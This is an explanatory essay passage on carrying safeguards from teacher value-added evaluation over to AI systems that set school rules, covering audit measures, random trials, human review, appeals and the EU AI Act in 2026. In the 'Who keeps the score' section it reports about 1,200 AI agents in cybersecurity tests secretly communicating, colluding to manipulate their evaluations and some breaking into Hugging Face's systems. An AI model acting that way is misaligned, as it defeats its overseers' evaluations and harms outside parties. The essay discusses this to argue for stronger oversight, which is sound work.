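The American Educational Research Association's 2015 statement is the fullest professional standard for value-added scores. NEPC's *Just Released*, a summary by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, who contributed to the statement, quotes its eight conditions. In short:

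- The tests must be reliable and must measure the subject the teacher actually taught.
- Separate evidence must support each claim that a district bases on the scores.
- Scores must cover several years and enough students, and must come with estimates of uncertainty.
- The tests must be comparable from year to year.
- Districts must not calculate scores for grades or subjects that lack validated tests.
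- Districts must never use the scores alone.
- Whoever requires the scores must keep monitoring their quality and their effects, including unintended ones.
- Reports must give the error in each rating, estimate how often the cutoffs misclassify teachers, and justify the weight of each measure.

The statement says that any material departure from these conditions should rule out using the scores. It also calls for "high-quality, audited test data," as Education Week (2015) reports. These conditions are much stricter than the constitutional standard. Judges let Florida and Tennessee rate some teachers on subjects they did not teach, which the association's conditions forbid.

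AERA said that most evaluation systems could not meet the conditions. Mathematica's *AERA Sets a Low Bar for Teacher Evaluation* (2016) replied that most models in use met them easily. Both readings were possible because the conditions set few numerical thresholds. "Multiple years" could mean two or five, and nobody defined "sufficient numbers of students." A district that adopts similar conditions for an AI system should set the thresholds before it sees any results.

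Brookings' *Response to AERA statement on value-added measures* objected that the association had issued no similar warnings about the alternatives to those measures. The same objection applies to AI, so a district should compare an AI's rules with the ones its officials would otherwise write, which may never have been tested.

### Longer averages and error bands

Averaging results over time reduces noise for an AI's policies, as it does for teachers' scores, but only if what is being measured stays roughly the same. Teachers change slowly, but a system that rewrites its rule every month never has more than a month of data on any version. For averaging to work, the district has to set a minimum period between changes, based on how noisy the outcome is rather than how fast the software can act.

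Error bands need less adaptation. The system can report a range for each rule's effect and keep the current rule when it finds no clear difference. The American Statistical Association also called for studies of how much value-added estimates depend on the choice of model. If the rule an AI system recommends changes when an analyst leaves out the smallest schools, for example, the evidence is too weak to act on.

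Neither safeguard removes the bias from sorting or gaming.

### Several measures, and one without a reward

A second measure can reveal what the first one misses, as absences and course grades did for test scores in Jackson's work. It no longer works as a check if people adjust it to match the first, as some Houston administrators did with classroom ratings.

Measures produced by AI can lose their independence even if no one adjusts them. Suppose a district uses three programs to grade essays, rate recorded lessons and summarize parent surveys, and each is wrong about a teacher 10 percent of the time. All three will be wrong together in 1 of 1,000 cases if their errors are unrelated, but in 1 of 10 if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that agreement between agents that share a model may provide little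 independent evidence. It suggests choosing reviewers from different model families and recording each judgment before the reviewers see one another's.

Manheim proposes making measures harder to game by keeping some secret, choosing among them at random, or choosing them after the work is done. He warns that secrecy undermines trust and the perception of fairness. A teacher also could not contest a secret measure. A district could avoid most of these problems by publishing every measure it uses to judge people and keeping secret only some of the measures it uses to judge the AI.

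An audit measure is a stronger safeguard because nobody is rewarded or penalized for the result. Studies of school accountability and teacher evaluation have used the low-stakes National Assessment of Educational Progress this way. In Chile, teachers' ratings jumped when they were re-evaluated, but their students' learning improved little.

Audit measures carry over well, provided that developers don't use the results to choose between versions of the system. Suppose a version that games the main measure has a 10 percent chance of passing the audit by luck. If the developer submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one will pass is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). The district should limit the number of attempts and use fresh data for each one. It should also expect to pay for the audit indefinitely, since a test that carried no reward can start to carry one when a school board quotes its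 results.

### Trials that the system doesn't run

Random assignment protects against a problem that misleads any system trained on records, which is that past decisions were made for reasons the records don't show. Introducing a change in phases can give much the same protection if the order is random. New York moved to central exam grading in two stages, which made it hard to dispute what had inflated the scores.

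Assigning schools to rules by lottery may work better for AI than it did for teacher policy. Software can easily apply different rules in different schools, whereas a principal might resent the lottery. But the AI should not choose which schools take part, which outcome counts or when the trial ends. If it tests a rule that has no effect after each of ten school months and stops at the first statistically significant result, it will report an effect about 19 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. The district can prevent this by fixing the end date in advance.

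A lottery also can't detect gaming caused by the new rule. A trial measures whatever is recorded, so it needs an audit measure too.

### Who keeps the score

The strongest evidence for separating those who pursue a target from those who measure it also comes from New York, where central grading ended the score inflation. In Atlanta, by contrast, the staff who needed high scores also had access to students' answer sheets.

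Moving the papers to another building was enough for people, but an AI may need technical barriers as well. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorized way to communicate and organized efforts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation. An AI that optimizes a district's results should therefore be unable to edit attendance records, test scores or the program that evaluates it.

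Separation also depends on contracts. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that decides how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer requires a minimum level of auditability before buying, and the vendor provides exactly that. The customer can monitor the system afterwards, but if switching to a competitor is expensive, it can do little about any problems it finds, so it has less reason to look for them.

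In Burnat and Davidson's example, the system causes harm with a probability of 60 percent if the vendor does nothing. Without an independent audit, the probability is 37 percent when switching vendors is expensive and 27 percent when it is cheaper. Adding strong independent audit rights to cheaper switching reduces it to zero. In their equations, such an audit would do this even if switching were expensive, because penalties would no longer depend on the customer's monitoring. They chose the input values for illustration, so only the direction of the effects matters. Houston's school district was in a similar position to the customer in the example, since it relied on SAS for the scores and did not check them.

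### Enough information to repeat the result

The Houston ruling depended on whether a teacher could verify a score. A language model's decision is harder to verify because the model may give a different answer to the same question the next day. To let a teacher check the decision, the district would have to save the exact model version, the instructions, the data and any random settings, as well as release the code.

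When an AI sets a general rule, the record should also include every rule it tried and the result of each. Someone who sees only the chosen rule can't tell whether it was the best of two or the best of 1,000, so they can't estimate how much of its lead was luck.

Publishing all the data would expose students' private information. An independent auditor could instead repeat the analysis under a confidentiality agreement and publish the findings. Teachers would still need their own data, because an auditor who confirms that the program works in general may not notice that one class list is wrong.

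Disclosure helps uncover mistakes only if someone with the time and the right data looks for them, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health-risk algorithm.

### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Experiments on human review give mixed results. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the advice was right, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so even experts often followed bad advice.

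Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) were able to study this because a software fault had given staff some incorrect scores. Staff had other information about each family, so they were not judging the score by itself.

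Reviewers can also override good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who made bail decisions with the help of an algorithm. They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. A high override rate therefore does not prove that review is working.

Reviewers may also stop gathering information when a machine usually decides. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) analyze this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In simplified form, a reviewer will investigate a case if:

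chance of an error × chance that an override stands × value of correcting the error > cost of investigating

Suppose checking a case takes a reviewer an hour, the reviewer thinks correcting an error is worth ten hours of work, and overrides always stand. If the machine is wrong in 20 percent of cases, the expected value of checking is two hours, so the reviewer checks every case. If a better machine is wrong in only 5 percent, the expected value falls to half an hour and the reviewer stops checking. If checking always finds the error, the better machine leads to worse final decisions, because 5 percent are now wrong instead of none.

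That might still be a sensible use of time if an error did no more harm than the loss of ten hours. But the reviewer usually has far less at stake than the teacher who loses a job. Athey and colleagues show that an organization that wants people to keep investigating may do better by giving them the authority to decide, or even by investing less in the machine's reliability.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that automating entry-level jobs may reduce the supply of experts in the longer term, because people learn to check work by first doing it. It also warns that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. The argument is theoretical, but the second warning is consistent with what happens when several measures depend on one model.

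Changing the procedure can improve review. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants liked these designs less. A district could also add known errors to the queue and count how many its reviewers find, as airport security agencies do when they test screeners with images of fake weapons.

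Reviewers also need useful reasons from the AI. In the banking experiment by de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, the model gave no specific or adequately explained reason for 27 percent of the cases it deferred under a written policy. The share fell to 7 percent when fixed rules outside the model handled the clear-cut cases. The improvement came from the rules' standard messages, which automatically received full marks, while the model's own explanations got no better.

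Adequate reasons also don't guarantee accurate decisions. When the researchers removed information from the case files, the accuracy of the system with fixed rules fell from 91 to 39 percent, but the system still gave adequate reasons for more than 90 percent of deferrals.

Human approval carries over only in part. It can work for individual cases if reviewers have time, independent information and real authority. It works poorly for general rules, because a school board member can't tell from the proposal whether a dismissal cutoff of 5 percent is better than one of 3 percent. Niu recommends recording which evidence the system showed to officials, which it left out and which options it offered. This record would at least let someone else find out what the board wasn't shown.

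### Why appeals don't repair a bad rule

Notice, reasons and a hearing can correct a factual error about one person. These safeguards carry over to individual AI decisions with the changes already described, mainly better records and reviewers who don't rely on the model under review. Törnberg notes that appeals can reproduce the original bias unless they are truly independent.

An appeal over a score usually won't help a teacher who objects to the cutoff. Even if she wins an exception, the rule still applies to everyone else. A rule can also harm people who have no decision of their own to appeal, such as students who would have gained from a tutoring program that an AI canceled before they enrolled. Michigan's experience also shows that many people with good grounds for an appeal never file one.

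Other procedures deal with the rule itself. For example, US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before adopting it. Comments can reveal problems that no dataset contains, such as a bus that always arrives after the first bell. Nobody can hold a meaningful consultation every month, so a board could ask for comments once a year on the system's goal, the rules it may change and how far it may change them. Organized groups will comment more than busy parents, so the board should not treat the comments as a vote.

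Rules tend to outlast the reasons for them unless they have an expiry date, which makes officials defend a rule to keep it. Congress ended federal pressure for test-based evaluation in 2015, yet few local education agencies had stopped using value-added models by 2023, according to Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating the validity evidence surrounding the use of value-added models*. They read this as a sign that the agencies believed in the models, but habit may be part of the reason. Expiry dates also create uncertainty for teachers and families, who need to know which rules will apply next year.

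In a reversible trial, the district keeps the old rule running in some schools and decides beforehand which results would end the new one. Independent reviewers can then examine the new rule's total effects, including those on people who never complained. The reviewers need the power to suspend the rule, not just propose amendments, because patching every exploit in SocioHack never ended the search for loopholes.

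### An attendance policy that changes every month

Suppose a district tells an AI system to reduce recorded absence. Each month, the system can change when schools contact parents, which excuses they accept and what happens to students who miss too many days. Manheim notes that rewarding attendance may achieve nothing if the students who come as a result sleep in class or disrupt it. The recorded absence rate can also fall even if the policy brings no additional students to school.

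A hypothetical school has 1,000 students. Of these, 100 miss 40 percent of school days and the other 900 miss 5 percent, so 85 students are absent on a typical day. The AI then introduces a stricter rule. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it, and none of these changes is an improvement caused by the rule.

| What happens | Recorded as absent | Recorded rate | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
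| Starting point | 85 of 1,000 | 8.5% | |
| 20 frequent absentees move to an online program with separate records | 77 of 980 | 7.9% | Counting everyone enrolled at the start |
| Staff relabel eight absences as "school activity" | 69 of 980 | 7.0% | Unannounced checks by outsiders |
| Fewer students than usual have the flu | 65 of 980 | 6.6% | Comparison with schools under the old rule |

Recorded absence has fallen by more than a fifth, and an AI that sees only the rate will conclude that strictness works.

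The mild flu season affects comparison schools too, so they help the district separate its effect from the rule's. They also allow the district to judge the remaining noise. Suppose ten schools chosen by lottery use the new rule and ten keep the old one, and each school's monthly rate typically moves by 1 percentage point for reasons unrelated to the rule. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a real improvement of half a point would be hard to detect in one month. After four months, the standard error falls to about 0.22 points if the noise is independent from month to month, and the improvement would be just large enough to detect. The AI should therefore change the rule at most two or three times a year.

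The lottery doesn't correct for the change in enrollment. If the stricter rule gives schools a reason to move frequent absentees elsewhere, the comparison will include the resulting change in the rate as part of the rule's effect. Counting all 1,000 original students, wherever they are now, solves this. If the 20 who moved attend no more than before, the rate is still 8.5 percent.

Following students doesn't reveal relabeled absences either, because the false labels stay in their records. An auditor from outside the school has to arrive unannounced and ask where the eight students are. The auditor's pay should not depend on the answer, and the AI should not know when the auditor will visit.

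None of these checks would reveal an unfair penalty. Suppose the new rule removes students from sports teams after six absences of any kind, and one student has missed six days for hospital treatment. An appeal can put that student back on the team. But if 300 students lose their places, 30 appeal and 24 win, the other 270 may include many more mistakes. The district could review 50 of those 270 penalties at random. If 20 were wrong, it could estimate that about 108 of the 270 were wrong, and it should suspend the rule for everyone.

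### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains detailed legal versions of several of these safeguards, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on July 8, postponed them. The regulation was published on July 24 and was due to take effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

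According to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the list covers uses in employment and education. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared.

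Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that providers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as when a canceled tutoring program stops producing data.

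Two details of the Act would matter for an AI that rewrites rules. Providers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise. Six months could be too short, since Michigan and Australia took years to discover and correct their errors. The Act also counts a change as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. A provider that plans for monthly rule changes might therefore avoid a new assessment for each one.

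An AI that helps decide which teachers to promote or dismiss would normally be high-risk under the Act. The attendance system is less certain, because the high-risk entries for education cover admission, assessment, placement and cheating on tests. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions that significantly affect them, but not to an explanation of why a general rule was chosen.

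Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

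The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This makes it harder for an organization to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding nominal human approval. In 2025, the court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of how the system actually used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides what to disclose. The judge in Houston had no such procedure and could only question the policy and leave the secret intact.

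The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 that would make it easier to use automated decisions for contracts. The changes were not law as of late October 2026. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that member states had agreed on their position on the wider package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White reported the next day that the package was going into negotiations (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

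American rules are less unified. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office required federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. The memorandum doesn't bind school districts. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline, dismissal or tenure, and has barred uses that discriminate.

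Older laws would cover parts of the attendance case. Under the federal student-privacy law, parents can ask a school to correct an inaccurate record and have a hearing if it refuses. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that public schools must give students notice and a chance to respond before even a short suspension. These rights would help a student whose absence was recorded wrongly, but not parents who think the limit of six absences is itself a mistake.

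### When lighter safeguards are enough

Safeguards take money and time. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act adds costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Spread over 1,000 teachers, that is about €24 to €40 per teacher. A school with 30 teachers would pay about €800 to €1,350 per teacher if it bore the cost alone. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing the deadline for them only bought time.

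Delay can also harm the people whom the safeguards are meant to protect. If a better reminder message would prevent half a day of absence per student each year, a district with 10,000 students loses 5,000 days of school by studying the message for a year before using it. Trying the message would probably do no worse than annoy some parents. The district could reasonably begin at once, keep a small comparison group, let parents opt out and check the results at the end of term.

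A decision needs more safeguards when a mistake could do more harm or go longer before someone notices and reverses it. The reminder needs few, while a rule that dismisses teachers needs nearly every safeguard discussed here. A rule about sports teams needs a quick appeal and an outside check, but probably not a year of public consultation.

Officials can easily overestimate how reversible a decision is. Restoring last month's attendance rule takes a district minutes, but it doesn't give a student back a sports season missed under the new rule. Small changes also add up. After 30 monthly adjustments, there may be no school still following the original policy, and families and staff will have adapted to its replacements. Returning to the old rule would be another experiment, and attendance might not return to its earlier level.
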